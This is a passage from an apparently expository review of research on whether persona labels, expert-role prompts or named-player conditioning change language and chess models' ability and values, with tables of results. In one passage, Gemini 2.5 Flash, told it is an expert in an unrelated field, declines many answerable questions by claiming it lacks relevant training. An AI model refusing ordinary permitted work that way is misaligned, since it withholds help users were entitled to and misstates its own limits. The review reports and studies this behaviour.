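| Film reviews | 58.0 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
| Business reviews | 66.0 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 66.8 |
| Book reviews | 59.9 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| Electronics reviews | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 60.9 |
| Stance | 64.3 | 63.0 | 69.3 | 67.1 |
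| Sentiment | 62.0 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Occupation | 47.5 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Age | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.835 | 0.858 |

On all eight tasks, the author-trained model did better than the original model given each text alone. Giving the original model the author's earlier writing as well improved its results on occupation and age but worsened them on the other six tasks. Some of the author-trained model's improvement came from the extra text. The control model beat the author-trained model on stance and sentiment, two tasks for which few authors had any earlier writing.

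When Soni and colleagues also adjusted the model itself for each task, the original model could make good use of earlier writing on most tasks. Author training then added a statistically significant gain only for occupation.

Information about an author's history could also mislead a model. One reviewer had written mostly long complaints but then praised a Chinese restaurant and gave it four stars. A model given the earlier reviews predicted one star, apparently because it gave more weight to the reviewer's usual attitude than to the review itself.

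All eight tasks test whether a model can recognise facts and attitudes from someone's writing. They don't test whether it solves harder problems when it writes as a skilled author, or whether it makes choices that reflect the author's values.

### Setting traits separately

Labelling text with a name or web address brings in all the traits of its source together. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the label into separate features. They ran training text through an existing model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for picking out features in a model's internal activity, to find which features each short stretch of text activated. Filtering and grouping left 844 features. Each stretch's label marked some of these as present and others as absent, and left the rest unspecified. They then trained a new three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, to predict the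 text from its label and the preceding words.

A separate part of the network, the encoder, processes the marks. The part that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. Castillo and colleagues also spliced the training documents so that the preceding text would be less useful for predicting what came next, which pushed the model to rely on the marks.

They explain the purpose of the channel with a version of the mixture formula in which the hidden source is either Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to estimate the source from the text so far, so whoever writes the context can make it write like Reddit by including a few sentences that resemble Reddit. A model that receives the source through a separate channel doesn't have to estimate it. In tests, most of the effect of the chosen setting remained even with prompts written to counteract it.

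The separate channel also makes it possible, in principle, to set one trait without changing others. In the invented population of 1,000 authors, asking for an expert also made ambition more likely. Suppose that expertise, e, and ambition, a, were two of the features. If the user marks expertise as present and leaves ambition open, the model still has to infer it:

p(x | c, e = 1) = Σₐ p(x | c, e = 1, a) p(a | c, e = 1).

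If the user also marks ambition as absent, the model uses p(x | c, e = 1, a = 0) directly, so the proportion of experts who are ambitious no longer affects its prediction.

The model still needs enough training data to learn what the combination looks like. Castillo and colleagues' main experiments steer one concept at a time and don't test whether the model can separate traits that usually occur together. The features also describe the text rather than its author, so one might capture boastful prose, but an author's unstated wish for power would be much harder to capture.

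There is also no evidence that the separate labels improved the model's abilities. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on a broad test of knowledge, and a comparable model without the channel scored 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute Mancelle-3B's lower scores to repeating the training data nearly ten times.

### From pretraining to the assistant

Most people use a model only after developers have trained it to be an assistant, and that training may erase a persona learned in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented persona. The researchers had another model write short first-person reflections based on a list of values, then inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They put a special assistant token before each reflection so that the model being trained could learn to associate the token with a character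 who held those values.

The researchers then trained the models as assistants on 300,000 conversations. One version had answers in the persona's style, and another had ordinary answers to the same questions. The researchers tested the models' values with moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, such as whether an AI should report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug.

When the answers were in the persona's style, a three-billion-parameter model that had seen reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than one that had seen none. The persona's values carried over to these dilemmas only when the answers matched its style. Using the same assistant token in both stages had little effect by itself. Minder and colleagues use the term "persona binding" for the link between the assistant and the earlier persona.

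An early report by Minder and colleagues on a smaller model suggested that the token mattered much more. In that model, switching to a different token removed the persona's benefit when people tried to get help with harmful requests. In the full paper, which replaces that report, resistance to such requests depends much less on binding than choices in the dilemmas do.

Values from pretraining can carry over even when the assistant training leaves them out. Minder and colleagues took one article in the list of values, removed every conversation that cited it from the assistant training, and then asked the models questions to which the article applied. On average, the model with reflections cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full training. The model without reflections never cited it.

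The same problem could arise with a real person. Suppose a developer pretrained a model on Curie's papers labelled with her name, then trained it as an assistant in a completely different format. The assistant might know her chemistry without making the choices she would have made. But if users gave it her name, they might bring back the persona from pretraining, including values that the assistant training never addressed.

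### The missing test with names

No published study seems to have labelled pretraining text with individuals' names and then measured both the model's ability and its values when conditioned on those names, although a recent or little-known one may exist. This is the main gap in the evidence on whether a name brings out a person's ability and values together. Existing experiments either use other kinds of labels or don't measure both outcomes.

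A researcher could study the effect of author labels with fairly small models. They would choose authors with plenty of surviving text and train one model with each author's name before that author's documents, and a second with the same names shuffled at random among the documents. They would then give both models the same new problems and choices under each name. If better chemists' names led to better chemistry only in the correctly labelled model, the improvement would have to come from the link between the names and the writing.

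The authors would need to include able people with little ambition and ambitious people with little ability. Otherwise, a model that had learned only that able people tend to be ambitious could give the same results as one that had learned about each individual. The researcher could also repeat the experiment with a random string in place of each name. The model could then learn about the authors only from their own documents, not from what biographers and journalists had written about them.

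## Does telling a model that it is an expert make it more capable?

Anyone can tell a model that it is an expert by starting a prompt with, for example, "You are a world-class physicist". Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest such prompts in their user guides, according to *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School. The reasoning is that a model imitates a mixture of authors, and experts write correct answers more often than other people do, so telling the model that an expert is writing should make correct answers more probable.

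### Two early answers

A 2023 experiment by Salewski and colleagues seemed to confirm that telling a model it is an expert makes it more capable. They gave Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test. For a question about high school computer science, for example, the chatbot played an expert in that subject, in another technical subject, or in something unrelated. It scored highest as the matching expert and lowest as the unrelated one.

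In another of their experiments, chatbots described kinds of birds and cars while playing a persona, and an image-recognition program tried to match the descriptions to photographs. ChatGPT's descriptions worked about twice as well when its persona was an expert on the right subject. The program identified about 4% of the cars when ChatGPT played a two-year-old, compared with 54.9% when ChatGPT played a 20-year-old.

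However, Salewski and colleagues compared personas only with one another. Their neutral condition was itself a set of roles, such as "average student". Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas* that the study had no control without a persona. A model told it is a bird expert may describe birds better than one told it is a car expert only because the car expert role makes the model worse than it would be with no role.

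Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing control, which was the question without a role. They tried 162 roles, from mother to software engineer, on 2,410 MMLU questions with four families of open models. None of the roles did significantly better than the question alone, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than roles that didn't, as in the earlier experiment, but even they did not significantly beat the question alone.

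Zheng and colleagues also picked, for each question, the role that had done best on it, and accuracy rose considerably. Luck could explain this gain without any role bringing out hidden ability, because with 162 attempts at a question with four options, some role will often be right by chance. The researchers tried several ways of predicting the best role in advance, but these often did no better than choosing at random.

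### Larger tests

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. They measured the advantage of an expert persona p on a task T as

advantage = M(p, T) − M(∅, T),

where M is accuracy and ∅ stands for a prompt with no persona. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the advantage was positive or too small to distinguish from zero in 78% to 100% of tasks. The best results came from Llama-3.1-70B with personas tailored to each question. At a middle level of specialisation, these improved accuracy in 37% of tasks and never significantly reduced it. With highly specialised personas, Gemma-2-27B got worse in 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved in.

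Another model wrote each tailored persona after reading the question, for example an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which rounds numbers up. Such a persona also contains a hint about the question's topic, so some of the gain may come from the hint. Broad experts and experts with a fixed description, such as "an expert in math", gave no significant gain on average.

Basil and colleagues tested six commercial models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%, and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Models often answer a hard question differently from one run to the next, so the researchers asked every question 25 times with each prompt.

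On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. This raised its accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, but with so many combinations of model and prompt, one odd result isn't surprising. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with five expert personas, including an engineering expert that raised its accuracy by 8.9 points. None of the other five models gained significantly from any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses.

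The standard instructions used as the baseline in this experiment already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the results show what "world-class expert" adds to a prompt that already describes the model as intelligent.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found more consistent losses in small models. They gave each model an expert persona matched to the type of question, and also averaged its results over twelve personas that included a writer, a critic and a safety monitor. The table shows accuracy on MMLU for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last two models in the table had extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

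| Model | No persona | Average of twelve personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Every model did worse when told it was the matching expert than when given no persona. For three of the five models, the matching expert was also no better than the average persona, so the drop seems to come from having a persona at all.

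Llama-3.1-8B's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the persona led the model to answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Predicting future events gives similar results, at least for a short persona. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended. One told the model that it was a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predictions. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

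BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The superforecaster persona changed the score by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from nothing.

The expert persona made the forecasts more confident but not more accurate. On average, they were 17.1 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt.

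### Why ignorance is easier to prompt than expertise

Expert roles seldom raise accuracy, but ignorant ones often lower it. In the experiments by Basil and colleagues, o4-mini did worse on GPQA Diamond as a layperson, a young child and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) reports a milder version of the same pattern, in which a Llama-3 model scored 48.4% on college physics with no persona, 49.0% as a physicist and 44.1% as an artist.

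One explanation is that developers train an assistant to give correct answers, so its default character already answers about as well as it can. Calling it an expert therefore changes little, while a toddler persona moves it away from that default.

On this account, an expert role should help a base model more than an assistant, because the base model has no default of answering correctly. The Professor Smith experiment is consistent with this, since it used early language models with little assistant training, though a model can become more truthful without becoming more capable. None of the larger tests gave the same roles to both a base model and the assistant made from it. A direct test would have both versions complete an exam paper headed with either a professor's name or a failing student's, and compare how much the heading changed each one's score.

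The explanation that assistants are already at their best also doesn't account for some results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8.9 points from playing an engineer, and an expert role reduced accuracy in all five of the small models.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts a model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. In one of their tests, a short expert persona reduced accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. Models that developers had trained more heavily to obey such instructions also lost more accuracy. A persona can cause serious errors even on a simple problem. Without one, Mistral-7B correctly calculated that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3. With a mathematician persona, it started adding up the wrong outcomes. The instruction-following explanation would explain why any persona reduces accuracy, but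 not why ignorant personas reduce it more.

Sometimes a role reduces accuracy because the model stays in character and declines to answer. When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question, usually giving a lack of relevant training as the reason. The model still had the knowledge, so a user would be wrong to treat the refusal as evidence of its limits.

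Models don't imitate ignorance faithfully either. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that average accuracy on MMLU rose with the persona's level of education. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the same trend, but each level added only 0.7 percentage points on average, so the five steps from "uneducated" to "graduate level education" would add about 3.5 points. Real people at those two levels would surely differ by far more on university-level questions. The model seems to keep some of its own competence whichever person it plays.

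### What an expert role does change

Expert roles have clearer effects on open-ended questions, where style counts. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. Overall quality hardly differed between them. The expert roles made answers more structured and seem more expert, but also harder to read and less direct. They worked best for advice in medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt often did better on questions that called for a short explanation of a concept.

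Some apparent gains in ability may only be better presentation. In *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*, Olea, Tucker and colleagues found that expert personas helped more as questions became more open-ended. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 did about as well with a simple expert persona as without one. For the open-ended questions, GPT-4 graded each answer by its similarity to a reference answer. An answer can score higher on this measure because it has the expected length and tone, even if its advice is no better.

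Hu and colleagues found both gains and losses on a single test, MT-Bench, where another model grades answers out of 10. Expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. The researchers attribute the science gain to a more structured format, which the grader scored higher, and not to new knowledge. In the same experiments, a "safety monitor" role raised the share of manipulative requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. A role can apparently change which requests a model refuses more easily than it can change the model's knowledge.

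These mixed results suggest using a persona selectively. Hu and colleagues trained a small component to decide, for each request, whether to use behaviour learned from expert personas or leave the model unchanged. It used that behaviour for about 6% of MMLU questions and over 70% of the safety tests. With this component, Qwen2.5-7B kept its 71.7% on MMLU, and its average on MT-Bench rose from 7.56 to 7.76. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) treats final accuracy as too narrow a measure and weighs the benefits of a role against the resulting loss of reliability.

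### Names, colours and politics

If a persona can reduce accuracy whatever its content, irrelevant details should matter too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of twelve first names, as in "Your name is Gustavo", or a favourite colour. For each task, they compared the name or colour that gave the worst result with no persona. The two results differed significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The worst name or colour often did worse than no persona, but in 3% to 14% of tasks, again depending on the model, it did better. The largest drops were close to 30 percentage points.

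Choosing the worst of twelve names exaggerates the problem, because one of them will score badly by chance. But names and colours also reduced accuracy significantly on average, and larger models were no more robust. Names may reduce accuracy because they suggest an ordinary person, who would be worse at mathematics than the model's usual assistant character. The experiment didn't test this, and a favourite colour might simply distract the model.

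The researchers tried telling the models that irrelevant details shouldn't affect their answers, and having a model answer without a persona first and then revise its answer in character. Both methods helped the two largest models, which had at least 70 billion parameters, but made the smaller ones worse overall.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* also found that models given liberal or democratic personas scored consistently higher on MMLU and TruthfulQA than those given fascist, populist or nationalist ones. Most of these questions have nothing to do with politics, so the models seem to have linked a persona's values to its knowledge. Giving a model a real person's name may therefore change its accuracy through the politics associated with that name as well as through the person's expertise.

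### Einstein, Buffett and the generic expert

There is little evidence on whether naming a real expert makes a model more capable. No published test seems to compare a model's accuracy on the same problems when it is told it is Albert Einstein or the mathematician Terence Tao and when it is told it is an unnamed physicist or mathematician. An early demonstration, *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae* (2023), had GPT-3.5 select Richard Feynman and Emmy Noether as personas and used them to explore what a physics paper about slits separated in time might contain, given only its title. That can produce interesting ideas, but it doesn't measure whether Noether's name led to better physics than "an expert in symmetry" would have.

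Investing offers a closer test because returns are measurable. In *GuruAgents*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play five well-known investors and finance scholars, including Warren Buffett and Benjamin Graham, and choose shares from the NASDAQ 100 index. The test ran from late 2023 to mid-2025, after the model's training data ended. They report that the Buffett portfolio grew by 42.2% a year and the index by 29.4%. Three of the five portfolios grew more slowly than the index.

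The 42.2% figure looks wrong. In the same results, the Buffett version has a lower average annual return than the index, 26.0% compared with 28.3%. Compounding the reported daily returns over a normal trading year gives growth of roughly 28%, slightly below the index. Even a correct figure would cover less than two years, a period in which a few large technology stocks could determine the return. The Buffett version repeatedly bought Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

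The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of a name, because each prompt included the investor's principles, famous sayings and exact rules for scoring companies. The Graham prompt, for instance, gave a quarter of the weight to a company's ability to pay its short-term debts. A model could follow that formula without knowing who Graham was, and Kim and colleagues did not compare the named investors with unnamed ones using the same rules.

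Telling a model to play a famous expert can also fail to change the substance of its answer, so the user gets only generic expert advice. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests whether models keep investors' methods distinct. For example, George Soros is known for the idea of reflexivity, that investors' beliefs alter the markets they are betting on. If a model playing Soros talks only about economic cycles in general, the benchmark counts this as a loss of his voice, even if the advice is plausible.

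A proper test would give a model new problems in five ways: with no persona, as "a leading mathematician", as Terence Tao, under an invented name, and with a description of Tao's methods but no name. The invented name is needed because an arbitrary name can reduce accuracy by itself. If Tao's name did better than "a leading mathematician" but no better than the description of his methods, the gain would come from the methods, and a user could get it without conditioning the model on Tao. The test would also have to repeat every problem many times. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton report, says in Knowledge at Wharton's article *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that a model asked the same hard question 25 or 30 times may be right only a few times.

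### When the model knows better than the expert

A faithful imitation of Curie would underestimate the dangers of radium, and one of Einstein would defend his objections to quantum mechanics. The Einstein imitation also couldn't answer a question about quarks, which physicists proposed in 1964, nine years after his death. A model playing Einstein that explains quarks correctly is more useful because it imitates him less faithfully.

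Let h be the person's accuracy on a set of questions, d the model's accuracy by default, and m the highest accuracy the model is capable of. A faithful imitation can't score above h, and no prompt can take the model above m. The gain from faithful imitation is therefore at most

min(h, m) − d.

Imitating a person can raise a model's score only if the person scores higher than the model does by default and the model has ability that it doesn't use by default. PhDs score 65% on GPQA Diamond. A model that scores 50% by default and 60% at its best could gain at most 10 points by imitating a typical PhD. A model that scores 90% by default would lose 25 points if it imitated the same person faithfully.

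Some models are now in the second position even compared with leading specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from physicists around the world. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and coding tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so a model imitating any single contributor would have started at a disadvantage.

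Astra also gave several correct answers that at first looked like mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's. A perfect imitation of those physicists would have repeated the errors and so scored higher than Astra on the original answer key. Scoring models by their agreement with experts can therefore favour imitation over correct answers.

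A model imitating an expert might avoid some of the expert's mistakes. Slips in calculation are partly random, so a model that has learned from many experts may not reproduce them. Researchers can measure this effect in chess models. The model is more likely to reproduce an expert's mistaken convictions, because they help make the imitation recognisable. A user can instruct a model to apply Einstein's way of thinking to everything known today, but that leaves open which of his beliefs the model should keep.

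None of the expert-role tests described here included a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. An expert role could barely improve Astra's results on problems like those in *TheoPhysEval*, because Astra missed only one. Chandra and colleagues see more room for improvement in choosing what to work on. In their experience, agents that have to propose new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and they are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Naming a physicist with good judgement might help, although no test has shown that it does. It would be hard for a model to adopt that judgement without also adopting some of what the physicist cared about, because choosing a problem means deciding what is worth knowing.

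## What do chess models show about imitating a particular player?

Chess gives researchers a full record of an expert's decisions and an independent way to mark each one right or wrong, which they seldom have outside games. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) started from an archive of 7.95 billion games played on the website Lichess, with the players' accounts and ratings attached. An engine, a program that calculates many moves ahead, can judge the quality of almost any move in those games.

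Strength in chess also has a number. Under the Elo system, a player rated R_A who meets a player rated R_B should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 2000 should therefore score 0.76 per game against one rated 1800. Researchers run the formula backwards to rate a model. The base version of Badanin's model, CHSM8, won 139 games, drew 283 and lost 577 against an engine limited to 2000. That is a score of 28%, which corresponds to a rating of 1837. Ratings from different websites, engines and federations aren't directly comparable, so a model's 1837 doesn't mean quite the same as a person's.

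A model's likeness to a person can be measured too, using move match, which is the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the person played.

### Asking for a rating

The model Maia-2 predicts the moves of human players, including their mistakes. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a list of numbers for each category (Jiao, Eilender et al., *Playing Dumb*, 2026). These numbers affect how the network combines the features of a position, so changing only the category can change the predicted move, even when the board and the weights stay the same.

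Allie, a model by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treats ratings as a continuous scale. It learns one token for a very weak player (500) and one for a very strong player (3000), and mixes them for anyone in between:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500.

For a rating k of 2000, the mixture is 40% weak and 60% strong. Few games exist at any exact rating, but the mixing lets the model learn about a 2000-rated player from games at 1990 and 2010.

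A chess model set to a high rating doesn't always play at that level. Zhang and colleagues put several versions of Allie online, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. When set to its opponent's rating, Allie performed at about 1134 against players rated 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated 2500. Another version also searched through possible continuations before moving, and searched longer in positions where it predicted that a human would think longer. This version performed at 2528 against players rated 2500. The rating label could draw out only the strength that the network already had, and the rest had to come from search.

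Very low ratings cause a different problem. UniMaia (Siu and Istead, 2026) accepts ratings in ordinary English prompts, and its move probabilities shift smoothly as the rating rises. But when a prompt asks for a rating far below those in the training data, UniMaia drifts back towards stronger play. Siu and Istead think this happens because UniMaia steers a strong chess network whose weights they left unchanged, and because it was trained on few games by very weak players. Language models that play uneducated people similarly keep too much of their competence.

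### Inferring the player from the moves

A model can also estimate a player's strength without being told it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter model on 16 million Lichess games. The model saw each game as plain text, one character at a time, and was given no ratings or rules. Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

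The estimate also affected how the model played. Karvonen computed the difference between the model's average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 by weak ones. Subtracting this difference from the model's activations during play cut its win rate against a weak engine from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the win rate only to 72.3%. But when each game began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

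Karvonen suggests that random moves look like those of weak players, so the model predicts that weak moves will follow. The network already had the ability to win more of these games.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, found something similar in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model not designed for chess. He took puzzle positions from real games and gave the model either the actual moves that led there or a bizarre but legal sequence that ended in the same position. The model did half as well with the bizarre sequences. It may have inferred that the players were bad, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were. Karvonen's results make the first more plausible, but Carlini had no way to separate the two explanations.

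Carlini labelled his games as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. In one game, White played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that moves the king out on the second move, giving up castling and exposing the king for no benefit. The model, playing Black as Carlsen, moved its king out too, whereas someone trying to win would have brought out their other pieces.

Carlini's explanation is that people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious, and their opponents often copy them, as happened once in a game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The model was predicting how the record of such a game would continue, and including two world champions' names with very high ratings didn't change that. Predicting the record usually looks the same as trying to play well, because most recorded games contain sensible moves. Carlini thought the names and ratings made little difference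 in general, though he didn't test this.

### What a weak player's imitator still knows

If a model keeps its full ability while imitating a weak player, researchers should be able to find that ability inside the network. Jiao and colleagues looked for it in Maia-2. They collected 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher settings. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The low setting could cause blunders by removing knowledge about the position or by changing how the model uses knowledge it still has.

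To measure knowledge, Jiao and colleagues defined 172 chess concepts, each a yes-or-no fact that a program can work out from the board. One is whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. Many others concern a single square, such as whether the piece on it has more attackers than defenders. In 93.6% of the blunder positions, the model failed to deal with at least one of these facts at low settings but dealt with it at high ones.

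The researchers trained a probe for every concept at every rating setting. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly differed between the lowest and highest settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the rating changed the internal representation slightly without removing the information about the concepts.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Jiao and colleagues also tested whether this knowledge could produce better moves. For each of 71 concepts with enough examples, they retrained a separate copy of the output layer and kept the rest of the network fixed. This layer contains 8.2% of the parameters and turns the network's internal state into a score for each move. They trained each copy to choose the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting. They also tried steering, which strengthens internal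 features related to the concept without retraining. The table shows how often the model then chose the best move in new positions.

| Rating setting | Original model | Random features strengthened | Relevant features strengthened | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
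| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer raised the lowest band from 14.4% to 82.8%, although the rest of the network was unchanged. When Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on internal states from the highest setting, it still reached 80.0% in the lowest band.

The 82.8% figure overstates how easily a weak imitator could become a strong one. The researchers chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at higher settings. Each retrained layer also worked for only one concept, and it mostly did worse than the original layer on positions that depended on other concepts. Someone therefore has to know whether a position is about a fork or an undefended rook before choosing the layer, and recognising that is a large part of being good at chess. The concepts also describe only the current board, so the experiment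 doesn't show whether a low setting affects planning several moves ahead.

Even so, the results are good evidence that Maia-2's chess knowledge stays much the same whichever player it imitates, and that the rating determines how much of that knowledge affects the move. Someone who tests a model only while it imitates a novice may therefore badly underestimate its ability. Jiao and colleagues caution that they have not shown the same mechanism in language models. Those models learn about people from far messier evidence than a rating.

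### Playing like a named grandmaster

CHSM8 accepts free-text prompts such as "play like Magnus Carlsen", so a user can ask it to imitate one player rather than the thousands who share a rating. Badanin trained it partly on online games by 99 of the world's top 100 players, pairing each game with a prompt that named the player. He then tested it on 2,768 other games by the same players.

With the player's own name in the prompt, the model's first choice matched the player's move 56.2% of the time. It matched 55.0% of the time with another top player's name and 54.7% with no prompt. A random legal move would have matched 5.8% of the time. The right name worked better than the wrong one for 88 of the 99 players, so the model had learned something about individuals. But the right name added only 1.5 percentage points over no prompt, and any top player's name would have added about 0.3 of those.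 A related model that takes no text, and that Badanin had trained further on games by strong players, matched 55.8% of the time.

An earlier version of CHSM8 hardly responded to names. It compressed each prompt into a single list of numbers before passing it to the chess network, and the name tended to get lost. When Badanin put a player's name inside a longer description of a style, the compressed version identified the right player only 53% of the time. When a name has no effect, the model may have failed to detect the name, even if it has learned a lot about the person.

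Fine-tuning on one player's games didn't do much better. Badanin fine-tuned a separate model for each of 14 players. For seven of them, the table shows how often the model's move matched the player's in new games, before and after fine-tuning.

| Player | Training games | Before | After | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | 19,997 | 54.0% | 57.2% | −40 |
| Vincent Keymer | 10,906 | 53.8% | 56.7% | −3 |
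| Anatoly Karpov | 3,128 | 51.9% | 54.3% | +15 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 17,561 | 55.4% | 56.9% | +13 |
| Garry Kasparov | 1,727 | 53.3% | 53.9% | +10 |
| Alireza Firouzja | 19,999 | 55.5% | 55.9% | −6 |
| Bobby Fischer | 660 | 57.2% | 56.7% | −15 |

Badanin writes that the fine-tunes mostly failed and blames a lack of data. That may be right for Fischer, but the Firouzja fine-tune had the most data and gained 0.4 points, while the Karpov fine-tune gained 2.4 from a sixth as many games. Some players may be more distinctive than others, for instance because they repeat the same openings.

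Fine-tuning didn't give the models a grandmaster's strength. Carlsen's official rating is 2823. The model fine-tuned on his games performed at 1903 against an engine, within the margin of error of the 1890 it started from. The two scales differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. The Carlsen model also scored only 21% against Maia-3, a newer model that predicts human moves in general. It can match Carlsen's move 57% of the time and still be much weaker than he is, because in most positions any strong player would choose the same move. Carlsen wins in the remaining positions, where finding the move takes calculation that the model can't do. Only Nakamura's model clearly changed in strength, and it got weaker as its play became more like his.

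In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each of ten grandmasters and found differences of about the same size. On average, a grandmaster's own model matched 48.3% of his moves in new games, the other nine models matched 46.6%, and the model they all started from matched 46.3%. One model did slightly worse on its own grandmaster than the others did. The models' probabilities favoured their own player most clearly in the opening, where grandmasters have well-known preferences, but the advantage continued into the endgame.

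All ten models became stronger than the model they started from. They scored between 57.8% and 65.6% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, while the original model scored 54.1%. Karvonen rates that setting at roughly 1300, so the ten models were still weak, even though they had picked up grandmasters' habits. They also lost many games by attempting illegal moves.

Frisoni and colleagues then combined five of the models into one network that chose two of them at each step. It scored 15 points higher than the original model and beat similar networks built from models trained on random shares of the same games. Dividing the data by player therefore made the models more useful together, even though each model imitated its own player only slightly better than the other models did.

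Top grandmasters may be unusually hard to tell apart. Frisoni and colleagues note that methods for recognising players by their moves have worked mainly on large groups of amateurs, whose habits and mistakes vary more. Badanin mentions another system, Maia4All, that models individual players from as few as 20 games. At the average game length in Badanin's data, that is fewer than 700 moves by the player. Nearly all of such a model's chess ability must therefore come from other people's games, and the player's 20 games can only adjust it.

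### Why some requests change the play and others don't

CHSM8 follows requests about style far more readily than requests about strength. When Badanin told it to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 94% of games, compared with 13% without a prompt. But "play like an 800 rated player" and "play badly on purpose" made no measurable difference to its strength. In an earlier version, ratings ranged from 1765 to 1836 across eight requests for strong play and from 1778 to 1839 across eight requests for weak play.

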